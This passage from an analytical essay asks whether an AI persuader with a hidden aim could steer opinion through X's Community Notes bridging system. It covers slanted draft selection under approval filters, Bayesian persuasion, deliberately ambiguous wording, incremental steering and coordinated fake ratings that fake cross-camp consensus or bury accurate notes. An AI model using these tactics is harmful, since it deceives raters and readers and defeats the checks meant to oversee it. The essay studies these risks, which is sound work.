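In the first row, raters don't react to how hard a draft pushes the goal, so the approved drafts vary in push as much as any other hundred. In the second row, drafts that push harder tend to lose approval. The 100 best-liked drafts average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in approval, so they lean away from the goal by half that, or 0.9, on average. The most slanted of them is about 2.2 above that average, so it still leans toward the goal by about 1.3. The approval requirement therefore limits steering only to the extent that raters notice and dislike the push.

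These figures probably overstate what a persuader could do. If a model's 1,000 drafts are very similar, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations may be too small to matter. The persuader also has to predict each draft's push, and if its predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the real effect on readers, the 2.5 in the first row would shrink to about 0.75. Past ratings are public, but there is no comparable record of how notes change readers' opinions, so the persuader would have to run its own experiments.

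### Persuading people who know what the persuader wants

This kind of selection can work even on careful readers who allow for the writer's motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can gain even when the audience knows what the persuader wants and how the persuader gathered the evidence. The audience in the paper is Bayesian, meaning that it updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

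In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses which investigation to run, but he must by law report its full outcome. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation shows for certain whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation leads her to convict 60% of the time.

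The same arithmetic applies to a claim that the immigration bill will shorten waiting times. Suppose 30 out of 100 such bills would shorten them. The persuader designs a study that gives a favourable result for all 30, and also for 30 of the 70 bills that would not work. Half of the 60 bills with favourable results would work, so a favourable result raises the audience's belief to 0.5. An audience that supports a bill once its belief reaches 0.5 will support all 60.

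The audience's average belief is still 0.3, because belief is 0.5 for 60 of the bills and zero for the other 40. A persuader who only wanted to raise the average belief would gain nothing from any study. The gain here comes from the threshold for support, which votes also have. The study raises belief just enough to reach that threshold for 60 bills and lets it fall to zero for the other 40, which the audience was not going to support anyway.

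Now suppose a second group also has to agree, and it supports a bill only if the bill has at least a 75% chance of being good. The study can then let through only 10 of the 70 bad bills along with the 30 good ones, because 30 out of 40 is 75%. The persuader still wins 40% of the time, although the claim is true in only 30% of cases. But adding the sceptical group has cut the number of bad bills that win support by two thirds, from 30 to 10.

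The benefit goes to the group that acts at 0.5. One way to explain the sceptics' threshold of 0.75 is that a bad bill would harm them three times as much as a good bill would help them. Thirty gains of 1 and ten losses of 3 then cancel out, so the sceptics are no better off than if there had been no study. The other group gives gains and losses equal weight, and it gets thirty gains and only ten losses. If it had decided alone, it would have had thirty of each.

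### What the model assumes

In the model, everyone starts from the same probability, the audience knows the study's design, the persuader cannot hide or alter the result, and nobody else supplies evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials registered in advance as a case where the assumptions about design and disclosure are reasonable. Those assumptions are much less reasonable when a persuader publishes one note and withholds 999 drafts.

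Being able to hide results makes it harder to persuade a perfectly rational audience, because readers who know the persuader can do this will discount whatever it publishes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader does at least as well in their model as in any other communication game, so 60% is the most it can achieve with rational readers. But some readers take each note at face value. If the persuader could keep running small studies until one came out well, and then publish only that one, it might persuade these readers on nearly all 100 bills.

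Opposed camps rarely start from the same probability. Alonso and Câmara study this complication in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In the example, different starting points change less than one might expect, because a group that started at 12.5% and acted at 50% would need exactly the same study as the group that started at 30% and acted at 75%.

The persuader does need to know where the thresholds are. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who minds losses more than she values equal gains, and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this difference. If a study is designed to bring belief to exactly 0.5, it won't persuade anyone who acts only at 0.55. A simulated jury could help, but it estimates how much approval a note will get, and a reader may find a note helpful long before supporting the bill.

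In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an economist who was reading about persuasive AI doubts that anyone could define every possible state of the world in most cases. In practice, a persuader facing a real political question would have to work with something much rougher than 30 good bills out of 100.

### Whether a stricter voting rule protects the voters

Designing a study that has to satisfy two groups is a small case of persuading an electorate. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses the general case, in which a politician wants a proposal to get the set number of votes it needs to pass, and designs a public test of it, such as a pilot programme, before the vote.

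They prove that under a unanimity rule, every voter does at least as well on average as with no test, because the politician has to convince all of them at once. Under a simple majority, most voters do no better than with no test and may do worse.

Their simplest example has three voters and a proposal that will benefit exactly one of them. The winner gains 1.1 and each loser loses 1. Each voter is equally likely to win, so without a test, everyone expects to lose 0.3 on average and votes no. The politician then runs a test that identifies one loser. Each of the other two now has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 0.05, so both vote yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. The test result was accurate, and each yes vote was reasonable given what the voter knew.

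Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can lose in this way even if all the voters would make the same choice with full information. If the voters also agree on which outcomes are better, every one of them weakly prefers a stricter rule, up to unanimity, because it forces the politician to provide a more informative test. Without that agreement, some voters may prefer a looser rule, since a stricter one can also block proposals they would have liked.

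This is encouraging for bridging, because requiring both camps' approval resembles requiring unanimity between two voters, but the resemblance is loose. Under the simplified score, a note can pass with approval from everyone on one side and only 60% of the other, and a different 60% can approve the next note. A persuader could write one note for the blues who employ immigrants and another for the blues who worry about border security, much as the politician uses the test to win a different pair of voters each time. Raters also vote on whether to display a note, not on the bill, and most people the note might sway never rate it.

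The guarantee is also modest because it only compares voters who see the test with voters who have no information. Even under unanimity, the persuader in the example wins support for ten bad bills that a fully informative study would have exposed.

### Wording that each side reads as its own view

The same evidence can't win over two camps that want opposite outcomes. Greens might support the bill only if it raised immigration, and blues only if it lowered it. Evidence that it would raise immigration would then put off blues, and evidence that it would lower immigration would put off greens. A persuader might get round this by using words that the camps understand differently. For example, the persuader could point out in a note that officials will examine every application individually under the bill. Greens might take this as protection against blanket refusals, and blues as tighter screening.

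Politicians often do this, and political scientists have studied when it works. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, Shepsle (1972) treated a vague position as a lottery over policies. In his theory, vagueness helps a politician only if voters like risk. For example, a left-wing voter would have to prefer a gamble between a left-wing and a right-wing policy to a certain compromise. But in *Context Dependent Voting*, Callander and Wilson (2008) point out that the evidence suggests voters are, on average, somewhat averse to risk.

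In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) surveyed 1,001 American adults to test how vagueness affects support for a candidate. Respondents indicated on a seven-point scale how much they thought the government should spend on services. They then chose between a candidate with an exact position and one whose position covered a range, such as an unspecified increase. On average, the vague candidate was chosen half the time, so vagueness did not significantly reduce support.

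The most informative cases are the ties, where the exact position and the middle of the vague range were equally far from the respondent's own view. The table shows how often respondents chose the vague candidate.

| Type of tie | No party labels | Party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent stood halfway between the two candidates | 64% | 62% |
| Exact candidate stood at the centre of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
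| All ties | 48% | 56% |

Party labels helped vague candidates because respondents assumed a vague candidate from their own party held views close to theirs, but did not assume the worst about one from the other party. Notes on X carry no party label and readers cannot look up the author's politics, so a persuader writing vague notes would not get this benefit. If a vague note competes with an exact one that makes roughly the same point, the 32% figure is probably the experiment's closest match. Tomz and Van Houweling caution that respondents in that case may have read the description itself as a criticism of the vague candidate, since nothing else distinguished the two candidates.

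Without party labels, vagueness appealed most to people who liked risk or were unsure of their own preferences. Unsure people are also the ones a persuader would most want to reach. People who rate political notes are probably surer of their views than most, so vagueness would work less well on them than on readers.

Other results are less favourable to vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas used Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare in a survey experiment about the 2020 presidential election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two rivals for the Democratic nomination, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. Cahill reported on a London School of Economics blog that voters punish ambiguous candidates and that ambiguity correlates with negative feelings towards them, though the dislike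 may have come first.

All of this evidence concerns candidates. Vagueness is harder to use in a note, because a note is supposed to correct a specific claim in a specific post. But readers may not notice that the note's wording has two meanings. Someone who knows that a candidate has not committed to a figure can take that into account, while a blue who reads "examine individually" as tighter screening doesn't realize there is another reading. The tactic then works until somebody explains what the bill says. At that point one camp feels misled, and the note may lose its status.

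### Choosing what to write about

A persuader that avoids ambiguity can still favour one side by choosing which posts to correct. For example, 60 misleading posts about the bill might appear in one month, half exaggerating its harms and half its benefits. Other writers get notes displayed on 15 of each kind. If the persuader then writes good notes on the remaining 15 posts that exaggerate the harms, and ignores the rest, readers will see the bill's critics corrected twice as often as its supporters, even though every note is accurate and both camps may approve of all of them.

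Emphasis within a note works similarly. A 280-character note must leave out nearly everything about a bill, so an omission alone is not a sign of slant. Raters can object to a missing fact only if they know about it. Blues will know the most famous arguments against the bill, so leaving those out where they are relevant is risky, but an awkward figure on page 300 of a budget report is much safer to omit.

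The platform knows who wrote each note, so it could check whether an author's notes mostly favour one side. But an honest author's record can also be lopsided. If the bill's critics made twice as many false claims as its supporters, a careful fact-checker would correct them twice as often. To distinguish that fact-checker from a persuader, the platform would need an independent count of the misleading posts on each side, and the two sides would probably dispute it.

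Choosing topics is a limited tactic. The persuader can only respond to other people's errors, and it can't volunteer a favourable fact without a misleading post to attach it to. In the example, 15 more notes by anyone else would restore the balance.

Ranking can narrow the range of arguments people see. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) simulated the choice of arguments for deliberative polls, in which citizens consider both sides of a proposal before giving their opinion. Under attack by a large coalition of authors, the simplest ranking scored 0.23 and 0.22 for how completely it covered the arguments on two proposals. A random selection scored 0.44 and 0.45. A ranking that adjusted for the number of distinct authors scored 0.37 and 0.38, which closed most of the gap but was still worse than random selection. The attack required many authors acting together, and these rankings did not use bridging,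 so the result is a warning about ranked selections in general.

### A sequence of small steps

Blues who would reject a note praising the bill might accept that the current backlog is expensive. A week later they might accept that the bill pays for more caseworkers, and after that, that a similar law shortened waiting times elsewhere. Each concession is small, and someone who has accepted the first two may find the third easier to approve. If raters objected only to notes that shifted opinion by more than 0.1 on some scale, ten notes that each shifted it by 0.09 would add up to 0.9 without an objection. The algorithm scores each note separately, so no score reflects their combined effect.

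Splitting the case into several messages gains the persuader nothing with the ideal audience that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. One large study could include the results of ten small ones, so ten small ones cannot beat the best single study. The rule that the average belief must equal the starting belief also applies to the whole series. Alonso and Câmara build the politician's best test from two stages, one with results that all voters interpret in the same direction and another that wins over different coalitions. But both stages belong to one design, and the voters understand all of it. A series of notes can beat the best single note only if readers don't allow for how the persuader chose the steps. That is quite likely, since most readers don't know that the series exists.

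Forgetting would limit how far a series of notes could move a reader. If each note moves a reader by one point, and a fifth of the accumulated movement wears off before the next note, the total never exceeds five points. Few people would see the whole series. If readers had a one in ten chance of seeing each note, about 35% of them would see none of ten. Small steps would be more dangerous in a feed ranked entirely by bridging, because the same people could see the persuader's posts every day.

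### Suspicious raters and rival writers

The main objection to the steering argument is that bridging gives a veto to the people with the most reason to look for slant. A blue rater who opposes the bill will read a note about it carefully and may vote against anything that seems to help it. This suspicion makes the correlation in the table of drafts negative, and at -0.8 the persuader has almost no room to steer.

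Suspicion of motives is not enough, though. The judge in the courtroom example knows what the prosecutor wants and still convicts 60% of the time, because the evidence is real. Suspicion helps if it leads people to demand stronger evidence, as the group with the 0.75 threshold did, or to look for other evidence. The persuader's best study leaves its audience exactly at the threshold, so even slightly unfavourable evidence from another source would change the decision.

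A persuader that expects such checks can prepare for them, so checking has to be quite thorough to reduce its steering. In the earlier example of an audience that acts at 0.5, if a rival exposes half of the bad bills that the study cleared, support falls from 60 bills to 45. But if the persuader had known this would happen, it could have designed a looser study that cleared 60 of the 70 bad bills. The rival would expose 30 of them, leaving 30 good and 30 bad, and the persuader would again win support for 60 bills. Its total starts to fall only once the rival can expose more than four sevenths of the bad bills. If the rival can expose 80%, the total drops to 44.

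Rivals can also use the same methods to write notes that push the other way, and they don't need equal resources. If push and approval are unrelated, a rival that writes only 100 drafts and picks the most slanted of the 10 best-liked reaches about 1.5 standard deviations in the other direction. That offsets about 60% of what the persuader achieved with 1,000 drafts.

Rivals would probably learn the winning style quickly. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews experiments on competitive search, in which publishers edit their documents to rank higher. Less successful publishers copied the top-ranked documents, which made the documents more alike. This happened whether the competitors were people, software agents or a mixture. A similar style alone would not harm readers of notes, but if rivals also copied the persuader's choice of facts, nobody would supply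 the facts the persuader left out.

Rival notes can offset a slant only if somebody cares enough to write them. A famous immigration bill has many opponents, but a technical change to visa rules may have none who write notes. Readers also have to see both sides' notes. Notes from X's own Community Writer already get most of the views, so rivals would struggle to offset a slant in them.

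## Has text written to win broad agreement been shown to change opinions?

In experiments, people's opinions have moved after they read text written to win their group's agreement. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to write statements that small groups with mixed views would endorse. The machine was not designed to promote a position, and its users spent about an hour in structured discussion rather than briefly reading a note under a post. The results therefore cover only one step of the steering argument, from approval to opinion change, and only for an honest writer.

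### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A large language model, trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, turned each group's paragraphs into 16 candidate statements.

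A second, smaller model then used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The machine used the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, to combine the predicted rankings and pick a winner. It repeated this process to produce several statements, which the participants themselves rated and ranked. They wrote criticisms of the group's favourite, the machine produced revised statements in the same way, and they voted again.

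The predicted rankings serve the same purpose as the simulated jury in Supernotes. In the follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election based on these rankings contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. An earlier system by Bakker and colleagues (2022) used various formulas to combine people's predicted approval, from one that weighted everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied person.

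The Schulze method requires less agreement between sides than a bridging score does. In a group of three greens and two blues, a draft that all three greens prefer to every other wins even if both blues rank it last. In practice, the machine's statements still reflected minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place opinions and statements on a line from "agree" to "disagree", and estimated how much weight each side had in the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

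To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which a sixth member acted as mediator. The mediators received training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words compared with 105), but participants still endorsed its statements more after the researchers corrected for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

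Opinions also moved. The study measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 60–40 scores 20. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 participants, the score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups switching to the larger side. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

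The most relevant result for a persuader comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Its groups all discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in a consistent direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. These analyses were exploratory, and the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the questions without the AI mediator.

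### Learning, conformity or the statement's wording

Participants may have changed their opinions because they heard good arguments, because they saw where the group stood, or because the statement's wording influenced them. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement within their groups did not change. These people could also see which side was larger, so conformity to the majority is probably not the whole explanation. However, a statement presented as the group's own view may create more pressure to conform than a list of separate opinions.

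These people also skipped the criticism round, so the difference might come from the extra thought that criticism requires. But the groups with human mediators skipped it too, and they converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. A good summary of common ground therefore seems to matter, whether a person or a machine writes it.

Opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the larger side growing in 29–32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20–26%. This is consistent with conformity, but also with learning if the larger side usually has more good arguments. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group, perhaps because the statement persuaded them or because agreeable people are more likely to do both.

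Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements influenced participants and found no significant effect. In the assembly, they compared the share of a group's statements that leaned towards "agree" with the proportion of its members who moved that way. The estimated coefficient was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.25. At 0.25, the proportion of members moving towards "agree" would be 25 percentage points higher in a group that saw only statements leaning that way than in a group that saw none.

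The test therefore can't rule out a sizeable effect. It also records only which side a statement leans towards, so it would miss the slant of a statement that takes a middle position but mentions the facts most helpful to one side. A better test would randomly assign each group one of two statements with equal predicted approval but different slants.

Participants' own reports don't settle the question either. They reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds and no change in 60.3%. According to the follow-up paper, they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but people might say the same if a statement had skilfully steered them. Participants gave their final opinions at the end of the session, so the changes may not have lasted.

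### Objections to the machine, and the replies

Most published criticism concerns the goal of agreement, not the measurements. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as its goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM's blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Habermas has said that the researchers misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for promotion, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"*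 (2025), a blog post that reports on an article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

The original study suggested that people might endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The follow-up paper adds that common ground can be "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticize or reject. It also concedes that the format lacks much of the trust and empathy of meeting in person. These replies are reasonable for a group that keeps talking, but they help less if an outsider sees only the final statement and takes it as the group's settled view.

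### Steering and gaming AI mediators

The follow-up paper acknowledges that the machine relies on participants giving sincere opinions. A participant could misstate their opinion to pull the statement toward the position they want. The paper calls for testing such systems by deliberately trying to break them. Because the machine combines rankings rather than strengths of preference, participants should gain less by exaggerating how much they care than they would under a simple average.

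*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested a cruder attack on ordinary language models that write consensus statements. It took opinions from a 2023 UK experiment and added texts designed to amplify one view, erase others or change the subject. The models were vulnerable, but combining attack detection, structured summaries of opinions and further training substantially reduced the failures.

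A mediator can also move a group when no one is attacking the mediator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations among charities after a five-minute discussion. In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups completed one round without a facilitator and two with an AI facilitator, which followed different instructions each time. The facilitators had no significant effect on how much members of a group agreed. But compared with the round without a facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower under one set of instructions and 3.8 points lower under the other.

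Transcripts suggest the facilitators did this by repeating and formalizing unusual proposals, which then became reference points for the group. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator and reported more trust in the process. The finding about charities was exploratory, and nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity. A facilitator with an aim could pursue it by choosing which proposals to repeat, and a measure of agreement would not detect this.

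Other experiments show that steering is hard to distinguish from reflection. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who thought an issue through with an AI before a group discussion shifted their views by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion began, compared with 0.24 in the control group. During the discussion, the control group shifted more, by 0.70 points compared with 0.55. The AI may therefore have brought forward changes that discussion would have caused anyway. According to the paper, the early shift could reflect either constructive thought or undesirable steering.

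*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two studies, with 894 participants in total, of an AI facilitator instructed to stay neutral. In both studies, opinions moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the proposal under discussion. The shift was small, and the discussion itself may have caused it.

### Slanted writing assistants

A persuader could also influence people by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about social media with an AI assistant that suggested text, either favouring social media or criticizing it. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society. Among people without a slanted assistant, opinion was balanced, and 33% said it was not good. If about a third of them also thought it was good, the favourable assistant raised that share by roughly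 12 percentage points.

Like people in the control group, the participants became more critical towards the end of their posts. The assistant therefore seems to have added to their own line of thought, and they did not simply accept a finished essay. They answered the survey just after writing, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

Unlike the Habermas Machine, the assistant in this experiment had a slant that the researchers chose. But it didn't need to win approval from people who disagreed, and it influenced writers, not readers. On Community Notes, a slanted assistant might first affect the contributors who use it to draft notes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) explores a wider version of this risk in a mathematical model, where an AI with a fixed bias rewrites the messages people exchange. The effect on their opinions grows as each person's opinion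 feeds into the next round.

### One public text for both parties

The same note has to work on everyone who reads it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments on political ads and found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. This suggests that such texts usually move people only slightly, but in much the same way. If that holds for notes, a persuader would not need different wording to move each party, but would need to reach a lot of people.

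Twitter's April 2022 survey, in which notes had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, is closer to bridging. But people wrote those notes, and the survey measured belief in a specific claim. A reader can accept that a tweet about the immigration bill is false without changing position on the bill.

Other evidence on readers' beliefs is limited. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. In another, by Kankham and Hou, people were less likely to believe and share misleading information if they saw either a note or a related news article. Notes worked better than articles against positive rumours but worse against negative ones. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, concludes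 that there is not enough data to judge how well notes counter misinformation. It also reports that notes lead users to reply more angrily to misleading posts.

Effects on sharing are better documented, but they are weak evidence of changed beliefs, because someone may refrain from reposting merely to avoid embarrassment. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduces later reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1% and views by 13.5%. Notes in simple language reduced reposts more than difficult ones did. Estimates of the effect on sharing also vary widely. One team first reported an average reduction of 61% and later found no effect on engagement.

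It is not clear whether readers trust a note more because people with opposing views approved it. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, people of different political beliefs trusted notes more than warnings without explanations, including one that said "Checked by other social media users". The explanation in the note therefore seems to matter more than the fact that other users had checked the post. But that warning did not mention agreement between opponents, and the notes and warnings differed in both their labels and the amount of information they gave. To measure the label's effect, an experiment would have to show the same note with and without a line saying that people who usually disagree had found it helpful.

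### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Conversation experiments give the best measure of how persuasive current AI systems can be, although the AI argues openly for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further the AI moved their ratings than each kind of human persuader did.

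| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

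Most of this advantage came from writing more, faster. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it moved opinion by 9.7 points, the same as the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Even the restricted version of the AI could write much more than a note allows. It averaged 55 words per reply over 6.4 exchanges, or about 350 words in total, roughly ten times the length of a typical AI note on X. It could also answer each person's objections. But the coached debaters matched it with only four or five checkable claims per conversation, so a short text with a few well-chosen facts might still persuade.

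The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, in a follow-up they had not registered in advance. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a note moved its readers by 2 points and that effect faded at the same rate, only about 0.3 points would remain. A persuader relying on notes would probably need to reach the same readers repeatedly or publish its notes just before a vote.

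Participants' sense that their chat partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Raters on X have more reason to check sources than people in a chat do, but the result suggests that raters who approve a text based only on how it reads would filter out few false claims.

### An experiment on the whole process

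No published study appears to have given a writer a hidden aim, required the writer's text to pass a bridging filter, and then measured whether the approved text moved readers towards that aim. The closest studies each cover some of these steps.

| Study | Writer had an aim | Selection for broad approval | Outcome for opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | no | yes, within small groups | measured the same day |
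| Parisi and colleagues | no | no | measured as donations |
| Slanted writing assistant | yes | no | measured just after writing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no | measured at once and after 5–10 months |
| Supernotes | no | yes | not measured |
| Twitter's note surveys | no | yes | belief in the tweet's claim only |

A direct test could use the immigration bill. Researchers would have one language model write accurate notes on perhaps 40 misleading posts, instructing it to move readers towards the bill in some notes and away from it in others. The model would write 1,000 drafts per post in each direction, and fact-checkers would remove any shortlisted drafts that contain false claims.

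The researchers would then choose notes in two ways. Without the filter, they would take the draft with the largest predicted effect on opinion. With the filter, a simulated jury would pick drafts likely to appeal to both camps, and real raters from each camp, unaware of the aim, would rate them. The researchers would use the most slanted draft with a bridging score of at least 0.40.

A separate group of readers, balanced between the camps, would see a post with one of the chosen notes. They would rate their support for the bill from 0 to 100 a week before seeing the post, immediately afterwards and a month later. The main result would be the difference in support between readers of notes written for the bill and readers of notes written against it. This comparison removes any effect both kinds of note share, such as making people think harder about immigration.

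If the difference is 3 points without the filter and 1 point with it, bridging would have blocked two thirds of the steering. If the difference is close to zero even without the filter, single notes are too weak to steer people, and we would learn little about bridging from the experiment.

Detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take about 7,000 readers, 3,500 in each direction, if support varies by about 15 points after allowing for people's earlier answers. Showing that the filter reduces steering by 1 point would take about 28,000 readers, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. They would also need many different notes, since one unusually good note could distort the result.

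Two additions to the experiment would address most of the remaining gaps. Some readers could see ten approved notes over two weeks instead of a single note, which would test whether small changes in opinion add up. Others could see the same notes with a line saying that opponents agreed on them. The researchers could not reveal the purpose until after the final survey, so they would do better to choose a bill that nobody is about to vote on.

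## Can the appearance of agreement be produced through the ratings?

A persuader whose text doesn't win enough honest approval from both sides can try to make up the difference with false ratings. As note A showed, extra support from a single camp hardly changes the bridging score, so the false ratings have to look as if they come from both camps.

This is possible because the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. If one person runs an account that has rated like a green and another that has rated like a blue, the model counts their joint approval of a note as agreement across the divide. Selvam and colleagues, who studied this synthetic consensus, stress that it results from how bridging systems learn who disagrees with whom, not from a software bug or security hole. Asking raters which party they support would not solve the problem, since people can lie about that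 too.

### Lifting a note over the threshold

Selvam and colleagues ran an offline simulation using X's public data and scoring code. They first tested whether fake accounts could take up different viewpoints. The simulated accounts ended up on both sides of the main disagreement, but not at the extremes.

For each note whose status had not yet locked, they then estimated how many extra ratings it would take to push its score above 0.40. The table shows the share of these notes that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift over that threshold. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

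| Notes with a starting score below | Share that could be lifted |
|---|---|
| -0.05 (the threshold for "not helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (the threshold for display) | 27.2–31.6% |

The lower figure in each range applies if false accounts can reach only the viewpoints they reached in the simulation, and the higher figure applies if they can cover the whole range found among real raters. The paper's headline result, that up to 10.7% of notes below the median could be lifted, is the higher figure.

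The paper calls these "lower quality notes", but the score measures approval. A note can score below the median because it is wrong or dull, or because so few people have rated it that the penalty keeps its score low. The study therefore doesn't measure how many false notes someone could get onto the platform. It shows that a few false ratings are not enough to get a note onto the platform if raters have clearly rejected it. The notes at risk are mostly those that raters like moderately or that few people have rated.

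The figures may overstate the danger. The study covers only the core model, without X's other safeguards, and assumes that nobody else rates the note after the false ratings arrive. In practice, a displayed note attracts more raters, who may vote it down again, so an attacker would have to keep counteracting them.

However, the method finds a set of ratings that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. Selvam and colleagues list several simplifications that could make their estimate of the number of ratings needed too high.

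Selvam and colleagues also found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which they consider a flaw in the model. On the graph used earlier, one unfavourable rating can tilt the fitted line so that it crosses the centre higher up. An honest rater who dislikes a note could therefore help it by accident.

### Why good writing needs less false support

False ratings and persuasive writing can substitute for each other. Suppose raters are evenly split between greens and blues, a note has the same honest approval rate on both sides, and any false ratings are also evenly split. In the simplified score used earlier, the note passes if approval averages 80%. The table shows how many false helpful ratings the note would need to reach that average.

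| Honest approval on each side | False ratings needed with 20 honest raters | False ratings needed with 100 honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 25 |
| 70% | 10 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 30 | 150 |

A writer who can raise honest approval from 50% to 75% needs only a sixth as many false ratings to reach the threshold. The Supernotes experiment suggests that this matters in practice, because a small panel rated the average Supernote only slightly below the threshold. Attention also makes a note harder to manipulate, since lifting a note with a hundred honest raters takes five times as many false ratings as lifting one with twenty.

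A persuader could also use false ratings to publish a more slanted draft. In the earlier example, it chose the most slanted of the 100 best-liked drafts out of 1,000. If false support let it choose from the 200 best-liked instead, the increase in slant would depend on how much raters dislike slant. With no correlation between slant and approval, the published draft's slant would rise only from 2.5 to 2.7 standard deviations. With a correlation of -0.5, it would rise from 1.3 to 1.7, and with -0.8, from 0.2 to 0.7. False ratings therefore help the persuader most when honest raters are good at noticing slant and bridging would otherwise have worked well.

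No experiment has combined optimized writing with manipulated ratings. Selvam and colleagues used existing notes unchanged, and the studies of AI writing assumed that ratings were honest.

### Keeping good notes off display

A persuader who wants the immigration bill to pass also benefits if notes correcting the bill's supporters never appear. Blocking a note is easier than promoting one. If a note needs 80% approval, each unhelpful rating cancels four helpful ones. A note with 18 helpful ratings out of 20 would fall below the threshold after three more unhelpful ratings, spread across both camps. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could pull many displayed notes below the threshold in the core model. X makes this slightly harder by letting some displayed notes fall a little further, for example to 0.39, before it stops showing them.

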